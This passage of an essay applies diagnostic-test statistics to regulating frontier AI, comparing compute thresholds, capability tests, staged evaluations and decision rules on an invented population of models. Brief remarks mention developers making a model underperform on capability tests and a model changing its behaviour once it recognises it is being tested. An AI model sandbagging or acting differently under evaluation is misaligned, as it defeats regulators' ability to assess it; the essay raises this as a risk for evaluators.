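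This is a weighted score. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each measurement contributes points and the regulator sets one cut-off on the total. The score can do better than the either-rule and the both-rule because a very high result on one measurement can make up for a low result on the other, while a slightly high result can't. When r is 50, however, the score is no improvement on the either-rule because it flags exactly the same models.

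With finer measurements, the usual tool is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of danger from several measurements at once. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* explains that this probability is the right thing to estimate because it always rises with the likelihood ratio and so has the same ROC curve. Wang and colleagues add that logistic regression gives the best combination only if its assumptions about the risk are correct. They find either-rules and both-rules attractive mainly because they are simple and easy to interpret, which matters at least as much in law as in medicine.

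A regulator who prefers a simple rule can still get much of the benefit by resetting the cut-offs. At r = 30, signal A is the best compute cut-off when compute is the only measurement, but it is the wrong cut-off in both combined rules.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Cost at r = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A alone | 6 | 98 | 278 |
| Either-rule with signal A | 1.2 | 230 | 266 |
| Either-rule with the higher line | 2.4 | 172 | 244 |
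| Both-rule with signal A | 8.8 | 15 | 279 |
| Both-rule with the lower line | 6.4 | 44 | 236 |
| Weighted score | 4.8 | 69 | 213 |

In an either-rule, the compute line should move up. Signal B already catches most of the dangerous models between signal A and the higher line, and the models it doesn't flag there have a likelihood ratio of only 1.0, too low to justify a flag. In a both-rule, the compute line should move down, because signal B removes most of the extra false alarms. Similarly, Sah and Stiglitz found that project evaluators should be stricter when one approval is enough. In a both-rule for AI, one test is enough to clear a model, so each test should flag more readily.

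Lawmakers who add a second criterion to an existing threshold should therefore expect to change that threshold too. Wang and colleagues choose both cut-offs together to get the best weighted average of sensitivity and specificity. They also cite a prostate-cancer study in which a second blood measurement, used only when the standard one fell within a certain range, improved both sensitivity and specificity. The rule for r = 30 has the same form, since signal B affects the result only when compute falls between the lower and higher lines.

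### When the signals err together

Everything so far depends on independent errors, and two signals for the same danger will often fail on the same models. Statisticians call this conditional dependence. They measure it separately among dangerous and harmless systems, with a correlation ρ that is zero for independent errors. Among dangerous models, the probability that both signals miss is

(1 − s_A)(1 − s_B) + ρ × √(s_A(1 − s_A)s_B(1 − s_B)).

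If ρ is 0.5 among dangerous models and zero among harmless ones, this probability is 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.15. The either-rule then misses 3.0 dangerous models instead of 1.2 and still raises 230 false alarms. At r = 50 its total loss is 382 units, against 347 for signal B alone, so adding signal A to signal B increases the loss. The two options have equal losses at a correlation of about 0.31, which is not especially high.

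Correlation between the two signals among harmless models helps the either-rule, because false alarms on the same model count only once. It hurts the both-rule, which relies on one signal to clear the models that the other wrongly flags.

| ρ among dangerous models | ρ among harmless models | Either-rule: misses, false alarms | Cost at r = 50 | Both-rule: misses, false alarms | Cost at r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
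| 0 | 0 | 1.2, 230 | 290 | 8.8, 15 | 455 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.0, 230 | 382 | 7.0, 15 | 363 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.2, 178 | 238 | 8.8, 67 | 507 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0, 178 | 329 | 7.0, 67 | 416 |

The last row may be the most realistic for compute and a capability test. More compute tends to make a model more capable whether or not it is dangerous, so large harmless models will often exceed both cut-offs. The both-rule would then raise far more than the 15 false alarms expected if the two signals were independent. The either-rule would result in a loss of 329 units, again slightly less than signal B alone.

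Some limits hold however the two signals are related. According to Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, the either-rule's false-alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the two separate rates. The both-rule's sensitivity can't fall below the sum of the two sensitivities minus one. In the invented population, the either-rule therefore raises at most 245 false alarms, and the both-rule catches at least ten dangerous models. The either-rule also misses at most four dangerous models, the number that signal B misses alone.

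In the worst case for misses, the either-rule catches no more dangerous models than signal B does alone. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that four of signal A's six misses are small models trained on biological data. If the capability test contains no biology questions, signal B's four misses could be the same four models. The correlation would then be 0.76, the highest possible with these sensitivities.

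Signals can err together even when they share no such blind spot, because danger comes in degrees. Suppose ten of the dangerous models are obvious cases, and signal A catches 95 percent of them and signal B 98 percent. The other ten are borderline, and A catches 45 percent of them and B 62 percent. The overall sensitivities are still 0.70 and 0.80. Even if the errors are independent within each group, the either-rule now misses 2.1 models instead of 1.2, almost all of them borderline. If borderline models also do less harm, this kind of dependence matters less than the number of misses suggests.

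### Evidence from repeated and paired tests

Medical studies provide some evidence on the size of this problem because they can give several tests to the same people. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) uses records from Oxford of 1,309 patients with symptoms who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test caught nine of the ten cancers, a sensitivity of 0.90. If the second test's errors had been independent of the first's, an either-rule would have raised sensitivity to 0.99. It stayed at 0.90 because the second test missed the same cancer as the first.

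Ten cancers are too few to show whether repeating the test raises sensitivity. The 95 percent confidence interval for the combined sensitivity runs from 0.60 to 0.98, and the absence of any gain depends on a single patient. Fanshawe and colleagues also fitted a model that allows for cancers missing from the hospital records. In that model, sensitivity rises from about 0.82 for one test to 0.89 for the either-rule, less than the 0.97 that independent errors would give.

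The evidence on false alarms is stronger, since 1,299 of the patients had no recorded cancer. The first test flagged 129 of them, and the either-rule flagged 177. The either-rule would have flagged about 245 if the two results had been independent, but their correlation in these patients was 0.48.

Different tests can make the same mistakes, as one would expect of a repeated test. Two of the Chagas tests that Marchiol and colleagues studied, BIOLINE and WL Check, missed eight and nine of the 79 infected women. If their errors were independent, an either-rule would have missed about one woman. It missed six, which implies a correlation of 0.67 between their errors. The both-rule has the corresponding problem with false alarms. STAT PAK and a fourth test, ADBIO, wrongly flagged three and 13 uninfected women. Two women were flagged by both tests, but almost none would have been if the errors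 were independent. All four tests come from different manufacturers but look for the same type of antibody, which may explain why their errors overlap. The researchers calculated the results of these combinations from the individual test results and did not try the combinations in clinics.

Dependence between the tests can also change which combinations of results are suspicious. Barreno and colleagues give an example with two informative tests, where a positive result on the first test alone has a likelihood ratio of 3.75 but two positives have a ratio of only 3.25. Neither the either-rule nor the both-rule is then among the best rules. Similarly, an oddly low score on a capability test could be suspicious for a very large model, because its developer may have made it underperform.

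The reliable way to find such patterns is to run every test on the same systems, some known to be dangerous and some known to be harmless, and count how often each combination of results occurs. Separate studies of each test can't provide these counts. A regulator who doesn't have them can at least assume several different correlations between the tests and see whether the preferred rule changes, as Fanshawe and colleagues do for the stool test.

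Choosing a different second signal may help more than estimating the correlation precisely. Wang and colleagues note that the standard blood marker for pancreatic cancer does not rise in about a quarter of cases, and that researchers are looking for markers that rise in those cases. Such a marker could be mediocre overall and still add a lot to a rule that requires only one of the two markers. Similarly, a regulator whose compute threshold misses small biological models could add a test of biological ability, even if a general capability test performs better overall.

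## Testing in stages, with a middle zone left undecided

The either-rule misses only 1.2 of the 20 dangerous models in the invented population but flags 230 harmless ones. A regulator who thinks that is too many can keep the either-rule as a first stage and examine the flagged models more closely before imposing any duties on them. This is staged screening, in which the result of one test decides whether another follows.

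Suppose the second stage is a full evaluation, in which experts try to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. It detects 95 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. Evaluating a model adds a loss of 0.1 unit, a tenth of the loss from a false alarm, and the evaluation's errors are independent of the first stage's errors.

1. The either-rule sends 18.8 dangerous and 230.3 harmless models to evaluation, about 249 in all.
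2. The evaluation confirms 0.95 × 18.8 = 17.9 of the dangerous models. The whole procedure therefore misses 2.1 models, 1.2 at the first stage and 0.9 at the second.
3. The evaluation wrongly confirms 0.05 × 230.3 = 11.5 harmless models.
4. The 249 evaluations cost 25 units.

At r = 50, the total is 2.14 × 50 + 11.5 + 24.9 = 143 units, about half the either-rule's 290. The procedure has about a third of signal A's misses and an eighth of its false alarms.

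Both errors fall because the evaluation adds a new measurement, and testing in stages lowers its cost. Böttcher and colleagues show that two tests given in series have the same sensitivity and specificity as the same tests given to everyone, provided the results are combined by the same rule. Evaluating all 1,000 models under that rule would still give 2.1 misses and 11.5 false alarms, but the evaluations would cost 100 units instead of 25.

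### A broad screen before an exact test

The best first stage is not necessarily the rule that works best alone. Here is the same evaluation after several different screens.

| First stage | Models evaluated | Misses | False alarms | Total cost at r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both-rule | 26 | 9.4 | 0.7 | 471 |
| Signal A | 112 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 351 |
| Lower compute line | 311 | 3.9 | 14.7 | 238 |
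| Either-rule | 249 | 2.1 | 11.5 | 143 |
| No screen | 1,000 | 1.0 | 49.0 | 199 |

When compute alone made the final decision, the lower line was worse than signal A, at 444 units against 398. As a first stage it is much better, because the evaluation clears 279 of its 294 false alarms, while no later stage can catch a dangerous system that the first stage missed. A lawmaker who adds an evaluation to an existing compute threshold should therefore consider lowering the threshold.

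Evaluating every model without a screen would be worse than using the either-rule. Testing the 751 models that the rule leaves untested would catch another 1.1 dangerous ones, worth 57 units, but it would add 37 false alarms and cost 75 units in testing.

Public health programmes often follow a sensitive test with a specific one, most notably for HIV. Gass (2020), in *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, recommends considering this for neglected tropical diseases, where officials use surveys to decide when to stop giving a whole population preventive drugs. In Gass's example, the first test has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 85 percent, and the second has 80 and 99 percent. If their errors are independent, the pair has a sensitivity of 76 percent and a specificity of 99.85 percent. Among 1,000 people, 20 of them infected, the first test alone would flag 19 infected people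 and 147 uninfected ones, while the pair would flag 15 infected and one or two uninfected.

This suits Gass's purpose, since too many false positives can keep a drug programme running long after the disease has gone. It may not suit a regulator who fears misses, because the second test removes about 146 false alarms but adds 3.8 misses. Even if the second test were free, it would be worth using only if r were below about 38.

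The order of the tests affects the cost but not the accuracy. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give figures for bowel cancer, where a stool test for blood costs $19 and a stool DNA test costs $649. If 2 percent of patients have cancer and a patient counts as positive only when both tests are positive, then by their figures testing costs about $51 per patient when the cheaper test goes first and about $651 when the DNA test does. The cost also depends on how often the first test is positive. When both tests must be positive, fewer positives on the first test lower the cost, because each one leads to a second test. When one positive is enough, more positives lower the cost, because a positive result ends the testing.

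Böttcher and Felder also show that the best number of confirming tests depends on how the benefit of treating a sick patient compares with the harm of treating a healthy one. At the same 2 percent base rate, if the benefit is less than 2.33 times the harm, doctors should require three positive tests, the last of them a colonoscopy. Between 2.33 and 20 times, the two stool tests are enough, and above 20 the cheap test should decide alone. Sensitivity rises from 61 to 68 to 73 percent as the number of required tests falls from three to one, because each confirming test misses some cancers. All these figures assume that the tests' errors are independent.

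### Two cut-offs instead of one

Some first-stage results may be clear enough to act on without further testing. A regulator can set two cut-offs on the probability of danger, leave alone the systems below the lower one, and flag those above the upper one. It then refers the systems between the two, in the undecided zone, for further testing.

In machine learning, choosing not to decide is called the reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the standard rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1, abstaining has a loss of c, and p is the probability that the correct answer is yes. The expected loss is 1 − p for yes and p for no, so the classifier should output yes if p is above 1 − c, output no if p is below c, and otherwise abstain. With c = 0.2, it decides only when p is below 20 percent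 or above 80 percent.

If a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, the lower cut-off becomes c/r. At r = 50 and c = 0.1, the undecided zone would run from 0.2 percent to 90 percent. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an equivalent method that picks the two cut-offs as points on the ROC curve.

That zone is too wide for the running case, because Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to declining to decide, as if whoever took over the case always got it right. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, allow for a follow-up test that makes mistakes. They derive a testing threshold, below which a doctor should neither test nor treat, and a test-treatment threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing. Here is the derivation for a model with probability p of being dangerous, at r = 50.

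1. Leaving the model alone has an expected cost of 50p.
2. Flagging it without an evaluation costs 1 − p.
3. Evaluating it costs 0.1 for the test, 0.05 × 50p for possible misses and 0.05 × (1 − p) for possible false alarms. This adds up to 0.15 + 2.45p.
4. Evaluating is cheaper than leaving the model alone if p is above 0.15/47.55, or 0.3 percent.
5. Evaluating is cheaper than flagging if p is below 0.85/3.45, or 25 percent.

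For a test with sensitivity s, false-alarm rate f and cost e, the lower threshold is (f + e)/(f + s × r) and the upper threshold is (1 − f − e)/(1 − f + (1 − s) × r). Without a test, the regulator would have a single cut-off at 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. The evaluation replaces that cut-off with two thresholds. The upper one is 25 percent instead of Chow's 90 percent because the evaluation misses one dangerous model in 20, and each miss counts as a loss of 50 units.

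| First-stage result | Probability of danger | Best action at r = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals positive | 43% | Flag without evaluation |
| Only B positive | 3.5% | Evaluate |
| Only A positive | 3.3% | Evaluate |
| Neither positive | 0.16% | Leave alone |

This rule misses 1.6 dangerous models, raises 25 false alarms and uses 22 units on testing, for a total of 127 units instead of 143. The total is lower because the rule doesn't evaluate the 26 models that both signals flag. Evaluating them would clear 14 harmless models but also 0.56 dangerous ones, and those misses would add 28 units.

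The zone narrows as the test gets more expensive, and an evaluation that costs more than about 0.88 units isn't worth running. The zone also depends on the duty that follows a flag. In the earlier example of three duties, keeping a harmless model off the market cost $20 million, and r was 5. If the 0.1 unit above stands for $100,000, the same evaluation costs 0.005 of these larger units, and the zone runs from about 1 to 79 percent. The regulator could therefore impose safeguards on a model because both signals flagged it, but should evaluate the model before banning it.

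This method depends on probabilities that a regulator can only estimate. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. *Classification with Rejection* offers a partial answer, which is that the decision-maker only needs to know which zone a case is in. For example, the 43 percent in the table could be any figure above 25 percent without changing the decision. The decision based on the 0.16 percent figure is less secure. If the base rate were 4 percent instead of 2, models that neither signal flags would have a 0.33 percent chance of being dangerous. That would put them just inside the middle zone, and the regulator should then evaluate all of them.

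### Stopping a test early

An evaluator can also work in stages within a single test, checking after each question whether the answers so far are enough for a decision. Abraham Wald developed the standard method, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. The evaluator updates a likelihood ratio after every answer and stops when the ratio crosses one of two bounds. If α is the acceptable false-alarm rate and β the acceptable miss rate, the upper bound is (1 − β)/α and the lower bound is β/(1 − α). If both rates are 5 percent, the bounds are 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 0.05/0.95 = 1/19.

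Suppose dangerous models answer 70 percent of a benchmark's questions correctly and harmless ones 50 percent. A correct answer multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Nine correct answers in a row take the ratio from 1 to above 19, and six wrong ones take it below 1/19. Most models give a mix of correct and wrong answers and need about 35 questions on average, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates would need a little over 60.

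A ratio of 19 makes a model 95 percent likely to be dangerous only if the starting odds are even. In the running case, a positive result on the full evaluation also has a likelihood ratio of 19, but only 61 percent of the models it confirms are dangerous because the starting odds are lower.

The two bounds need not be symmetrical. To cut the miss rate to 1 percent, the evaluator moves the lower bound from 1/19 to 1/95 and the upper one only from 19 to 19.8. Harmless models then need nearly 60 percent more questions before the evaluator can clear them. If the cost of testing in the running case rose in proportion, it would go from 25 units to 38, but the total would fall from 143 to about 119.

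Testing in stages saves the fewest questions when the decision is hardest. In the example, a model that answers 60 percent of questions correctly, halfway between the two types, would need nearly 60 questions on average. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks for language models, also finds that telling apart two models that perform similarly may take almost the full benchmark. Some of the methods it covers can escalate a case or abstain instead of accepting or rejecting it.

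Wald's bounds assume that each answer is independent of the others once we know the type of model. Benchmark answers often aren't independent, because several questions may test the same skill. Suppose the questions come in groups of five, and a model always gets a whole group right or a whole group wrong. After two correct groups, the calculated ratio would be 1.4^10, or about 29, so the evaluator would stop and flag the model. But the evaluator has only two independent pieces of evidence, and the correct ratio is 1.4^2, or about 2. A harmless model gets the first two groups right a quarter of the time, so the false-alarm rate is at least 25 percent instead of 5. Counting each group as one observation would fix this, but the test would take longer.

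*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses Wald's test to calculate how much text is needed to tell which of two language models predicts better. It starts with independent samples and extends the proof to some kinds of dependent text. An evaluator whose samples are dependent therefore needs a proof that covers their kind of dependence. For evaluations of language models, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) adds that the questions should come in random order and the model should behave consistently throughout. The stopping decision can be invalid if the evaluator chooses questions based on earlier answers, or if the model changes during the test, as it might if it recognises halfway through that it is being tested.

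### Limiting both errors at once

Capping an error rate, the alternative to setting a cost ratio, usually limits only one of the two errors. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, cap both by leaving some cases undecided. They prove that if the distributions are known, the rule that leaves the fewest cases undecided has two cut-offs on the likelihood ratio. In practice nobody knows the distributions, so they set the cut-offs from data:

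1. Fit a score to one set of cases whose true status is known.
2. Apply the score to a separate set of such cases. For every possible pair of cut-offs, count how many cases of each type the pair would decide and how many of those it would get wrong.
3. Keep the pairs for which the counts are strong evidence that both error rates are below their limits. The standard of evidence is strict enough to allow for having searched through every pair.
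4. From the surviving pairs, take the highest lower cut-off and the lowest upper one. (If these overlap, a single cut-off decides every case.) If no pair survives, leave every case undecided.

The method guarantees that both error rates will be within their limits at the same time, with a probability the user chooses (95 percent in the paper's tests). The guarantee holds however poor the score is, because a poor score only leaves more cases undecided. It also holds if the base rate changes. But it requires the distribution of scores within each type of case to stay the same, and future dangerous models may not resemble the ones in the sample.

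Rava and Gang tested the method on records of 6,172 people in Broward County, Florida, 2,809 of whom had a recorded new offence within two years. The score used age, earlier offences and the rating from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. They repeated the test on 1,000 random divisions of the data, with the same limit on both error rates.

| Limit on both error rates | Average share left undecided |
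|---|---|
| 30% | 35.5% |
| 25% | 64.0% |
| 20% | 95.8% |

At the 25 percent limit, the method kept each error rate below 24.7 percent in 95 percent of the divisions. A conventional method that had to decide every case kept wrong predictions of reoffending under the limit, but it missed well over 25 percent of reoffenders. To meet both limits, the first method made no prediction for nearly two thirds of the people.

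The error limits apply only to decided cases. Suppose a rule for AI models left 64 percent of the dangerous ones undecided and wrongly cleared a quarter of the rest. Its error rate would be 25 percent, matching the stated limit. But if undecided models are allowed on the market, 73 percent of the dangerous ones will reach it (64 percent plus a quarter of the other 36). If the regulator blocks undecided models instead, and the figures for harmless models are the same, 73 percent of the harmless ones will be blocked. A regulator who reports the error rate should therefore always report the undecided share too, separately for dangerous and harmless systems if possible.

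Cases can remain undecided because the two types look alike, or because there is too little data to prove that the rule works. Rava and Gang separate these causes in a simulation with 10 percent limits and 500 calibration cases of each type. The best rule possible with perfect knowledge of the distributions would leave 19 percent of cases undecided, while their method left 42 percent. More data would close most of that gap. Relaxing the standard of evidence would also close it, but the method would lose its guarantee. An earlier method with a looser standard exceeded at least one limit in 36 to 77 percent of simulation runs, depending on the setting.

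An AI regulator lacks data on dangerous systems. Even if a rule made no mistakes, the regulator would need 59 dangerous systems that the rule had classified, rather than left undecided, to show with 95 percent confidence that its miss rate was below 5 percent. The invented population has only 20 dangerous systems. For now, I think Rava and Gang's method is more useful to an AI regulator for finding out how little the evidence can support than for setting cut-offs.

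### Ruling out and ruling in

Breast-cancer screening offers evidence on what happens when one examiner sees only the cases another passes on. In *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that scores mammograms before a radiologist reads them. In a rule-out design, the radiologist never sees the images with the lowest scores, and those patients count as healthy. This is a both-rule, since a recall needs both the AI system and the radiologist. In a rule-in design, the hospital recalls the patients with the highest scores without waiting for the radiologist. This is an either-rule, since either one can trigger a recall. When a hospital uses both designs, the radiologist is left with an undecided zone of scores in between.

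Mastrianni and colleagues prove that, for several common models of how two scores can be related, correlation affects these designs as it affects the both-rule and the either-rule. Ruling out works better when the AI system and the radiologist agree more about patients with cancer, because the cancers that the AI system dismisses are then mostly ones the radiologist would have missed anyway. It also works better when they agree less about healthy patients. Both effects are reversed for ruling in.

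They checked the theory against three sets of mammograms. In Swedish data with 873 cancers and 7,850 healthy women, the AI system did better than the radiologist, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91 against 0.85. The correlation between their scores was 0.67 for women with cancer and 0.07 for healthy women, which favours using the AI to rule out cancer. With a cut-off that would rule out half the healthy women, the radiologist's specificity rose by 0.04 to 0.07, depending on breast density, and sensitivity fell by at most 0.002.

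American data from Emory University were less favourable. The AI system did worse than the radiologists, at 0.79 against 0.85, and its correlation with them for cancers was only 0.40. At the strictest of three cut-offs, ruling out raised specificity from 0.768 to 0.934 but lowered sensitivity from 0.763 to 0.622. In a population of 1,000 with a 2 percent base rate, this would remove 163 false alarms and add 2.8 misses, which is an improvement only if r is below about 58. At the most cautious cut-off, sensitivity hardly changed, but specificity rose only to 0.782.

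The third set came from a Dutch study of 150 women, half of whom had cancer. Ruling out, ruling in and doing both all improved on the radiologist alone, but none did as well as the AI system alone, which did much better than the radiologist. Adding a weaker examiner as a second stage can therefore lower accuracy, even when that examiner is an experienced professional.

These results were calculated from existing readings, not measured in trials, and they assume that radiologists would judge each image as before. Mastrianni and colleagues consider this unlikely, because radiologists who know that the clearest negatives have been removed may recall more of the remaining patients. Experts who evaluate AI models after a compute screen might become more suspicious in the same way, so a regulator should measure their accuracy on screened models.

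### How stages can fail

Fanshawe and colleagues point out that a sick patient whom the first test misses never gets the second, however good the second is. In the running case, even a perfect evaluation would leave 1.2 dangerous models missed at the first stage. If the two signals' errors on dangerous models had a correlation of 0.5, the procedure would miss 3.9 models, 3.0 of them at the first stage, and the total cost would rise from 143 to 229 units. A regulator in that position would gain more from a different first-stage test than from a better evaluation.

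The evaluation's errors may also depend on the first stage. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that if two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first, which helps a sequence that follows up only positives. But if the tests tend to flag the same harmless systems, false alarms increase, as they do under any rule that requires both tests to be positive. If the evaluation wrongly confirmed 15 percent of the harmless models it tested instead of 5 percent, the procedure would raise 35 false alarms instead of 11.5.

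Extra testing can also make a sequence worse. *Clinical Guidelines for Using Two Dichotomous Tests* (Hershey, Cebul and Williams, 1986) extended Pauker and Kassirer's model to two tests and compared ten strategies, which differed in which tests the doctor used, in what order, and what the doctor did when the results disagreed. According to Fanshawe and colleagues, the same researchers later found that an additional test does harm for some combinations of accuracy, base rate and costs. In the running case, evaluating every model the either-rule flags saves 219 false alarms, but it costs 25 units and adds 0.94 misses. If r is above about 206, the regulator would therefore do better to act on the flags directly than to let this evaluation overturn them.

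A second stage can also do harm if it gathers no new evidence. *The test characteristics of a biased or ignorant diagnostician* describes a senior doctor who judges a patient only from a junior doctor's report. Suppose each doctor is right 90 percent of the time, whether the patient is sick or healthy. The senior doctor recognises a sick patient if both are right (0.9 × 0.9) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1), so the pair's sensitivity is only 82 percent. An official who reviews an AI developer's evaluation report without running any tests is in a similar position. The review can still catch careless or dishonest reporting, but it shouldn't count as a second test of the model.

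### What happens to a system while it waits

Every further stage takes time. Böttcher and colleagues note that when medical tests are slow to process, doctors may prefer to run two tests at once, despite the extra cost, to avoid a long wait between them. A regulator could likewise start the evaluation before the capability results are in. Some time will still pass between flagging a model and deciding about it, and the rule has to specify whether the developer may release the model in the meantime.

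Doctors face this choice when they suspect a dangerous infection. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* explains that where malaria is common and no test is available, fever alone justifies treating a child. Doctors need less certainty when the case is more urgent. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports a study that presented clinicians with hypothetical patients who had HIV and might have tuberculosis. Their answers implied that they would treat without a test result if the probability of tuberculosis was above about 80 percent for a stable hospital patient, or above 3.4 percent for an unstable patient.

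The running case shows how much the default can matter. Under the duty to stay off the market, holding back a harmless model costs $20 million and releasing a dangerous one costs $100 million. If these losses build up evenly over a year and an evaluation takes three months, holding back a harmless model during the evaluation costs $5 million, and leaving a dangerous one on the market costs $25 million.

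| Default for the 249 models awaiting evaluation | Expected loss during the wait |
|---|---|
| Hold every model | $1,150 million |
| Release every model | $470 million |
| Hold the 26 that both signals flag, release the rest | $264 million |

The mixed default is best because the cut-off of 1/(1 + r), which is 17 percent at r = 5, also applies during the wait. Models that both signals flag are well above it, at 43 percent, and models that only one signal flags are well below it.

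The result changes if a release is irreversible. A developer who publishes a model's parameters can't take them back, so a dangerous model released during the wait causes the full $100 million of harm, while holding a harmless one still costs $5 million. The cut-off falls to 5/105, or about 5 percent. Fast evaluations make holding by default much easier to defend. If the evaluation took one month instead of three, the cut-off would be 1.6 percent, and the regulator should hold all 249 models. A release to a small group of users, which the developer can still reverse, may be better than either default.

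People may find it hard to judge this cut-off by intuition. De Rooij and colleagues found that calculated thresholds for treating tuberculosis were around a 2 to 3 percent probability of disease, while most physicians said they would not treat below 20 to 50 percent. One explanation they give is that clinicians consider it worse to cause harm by treating than to allow harm by not treating. An official with the same feeling would release too many models, because they would feel more responsible for blocking a product than for an attack that a released model enabled someone else to carry out.

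The default also affects how fast the evaluation goes. If models stay on the market while they wait, a developer gains by answering the evaluators slowly. If models are kept off the market, the developer has a reason to cooperate, but an understaffed regulator can block a product by not finishing the evaluation. A deadline helps with both problems only if the rule also states what happens when the deadline passes, and whether that changes if the developer caused the delay. The evaluation may also end without a clear result, and since no further test follows it, this last stage needs a single cut-off.

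## Choosing a procedure when costs and error rates are uncertain

A regulator choosing among these procedures may not know, even to within a factor of ten, how many false alarms do as much harm as one miss. This number is the cost ratio r. The table gives the total cost of six procedures in the invented population at r = 10, 50 and 500, in units of one false alarm. In the staged procedure, experts fully evaluate every model that at least one signal flags.

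| Procedure | Misses | False alarms and testing | Cost at r = 10 | Cost at r = 50 | Cost at r = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A alone | 6 | 98 | 158 | 398 | 3,098 |
| Signal B alone | 4 | 147 | 187 | 347 | 2,147 |
| Both-rule | 8.8 | 15 | 103 | 455 | 4,415 |
| Either-rule | 1.2 | 230 | 242 | 290 | 830 |
| Staged | 2.14 | 36 | 58 | 143 | 1,106 |
| Flag everyone | 0 | 980 | 980 | 980 | 980 |

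Each total is the number of misses times r, plus a part that doesn't depend on r. Staging removes most of the either-rule's false alarms, but its evaluation wrongly clears about one dangerous model. When r is above about 206, that extra miss adds more to the total than the evaluation saves, so the either-rule has the lower total.

Of the six procedures, the both-rule has the lowest cost when r is below 3.3, staging when r is between 3.3 and 206, the either-rule when r is between 206 and 625, and flagging everyone when r is higher. A regulator who knows only that r is between 10 and 200 can therefore choose staging. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, suggests similar reasoning, called breakeven analysis, when officials know the limits of a quantity but not the probabilities within them. For example, a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between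 $150 million and $5 billion is worth adopting because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

### Varying the other inputs

The other inputs are also uncertain. At r = 50, staging still costs less than the either-rule when one input at a time varies within these ranges.

| Input | Assumed value | Staging is cheaper if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the evaluation | 0.95 | above 0.79 |
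| False-alarm rate of the evaluation | 0.05 | below 0.69 |
| Cost of one evaluation | 0.1 | below 0.69 |
| Dangerous models per 1,000 | 20 | 75 or fewer |

The evaluation's sensitivity has the least room for error. Staging would still be worthwhile if evaluators wrongly confirmed two thirds of the harmless models as dangerous, or spent six times as much on each test, but not if they missed slightly more than one dangerous model in five. Correlated errors between signals A and B matter less to this choice because they add misses to both procedures. At the correlation of 0.5 considered earlier for dangerous models, staging costs about 230 units and the either-rule about 380.

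A lower base rate makes the either-rule much worse relative to the alternatives. If two models in 1,000 are dangerous, staging costs 46 units at r = 50, the both-rule 59 and the either-rule about 240. Flagging no models would cost 100, since there are only two dangerous models to miss, whereas the either-rule would still raise about 235 false alarms. If fewer than about 1.2 models in 1,000 were dangerous, the both-rule would cost less than staging.

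Changing one input at a time can make a choice look more robust than it is. If the evaluation's sensitivity is 0.90 instead of 0.95, it clears twice as many dangerous models, and the break-even r falls from 206 to 103. If r also changes to 100, staging and the either-rule cost nearly the same, at 344 and 350 units. With only one of these changes, staging would cost about 100 units less than the either-rule.

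### Expected cost and minimax regret

If the plausible values of r fall on both sides of a break-even point, the regulator needs a way to choose without knowing r. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, any acceptable level of risk depends on value judgments, including how to treat uncertainty. Decision theorists disagree about how to treat it.

A regulator can give each value of r a probability and choose the procedure with the lowest expected cost. With equal probabilities for 10, 50 and 500, staging costs 436 units on average and the either-rule 454. Each procedure's cost rises linearly with r, so its expected cost depends only on the average r. That average is 187, just under the 206 at which the two procedures cost the same. If the regulator raised the probability of r = 500 from 33 to 38 percent and split the rest evenly between 10 and 50, the either-rule would have the lower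 expected cost.

Assigning equal probabilities is a traditional default, which *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) lists as the Laplace criterion. Sunstein calls the principle behind it "essentially arbitrary", because someone who knows nothing about the probabilities has no reason to think them equal. The result also depends on which values the regulator lists. Adding r = 1,000 as a fourth equally likely value would raise the average to 390 and change the choice to the either-rule.

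The minimax criterion, which Abraham Wald proposed in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), needs no probabilities. The decision-maker chooses the option whose worst possible cost is lowest. (The equivalent for benefits is called maximin.) According to Charles Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Wald considered minimax reasonable when the probabilities don't exist or the experimenter doesn't know them. In the running case, the regulator would compare only the costs in the r = 500 column and choose the either-rule, which costs 830 units there.

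Leonard Savage called minimax "ultrapessimistic". The usual source for the alternative, minimax regret, is his *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). The regret of a procedure at a given r is its cost minus the cost of the best available procedure at that r. The decision-maker chooses the procedure whose largest regret is smallest.

| Procedure | Regret at r = 10 | Regret at r = 50 | Regret at r = 500 | Largest regret |
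|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-rule | 184 | 147 | 0 | 184 |
| Staged | 0 | 0 | 276 | 276 |
| Flag everyone | 922 | 837 | 150 | 922 |
| Signal B alone | 129 | 204 | 1,317 | 1,317 |
| Signal A alone | 100 | 255 | 2,268 | 2,268 |
| Both-rule | 45 | 311 | 3,584 | 3,584 |

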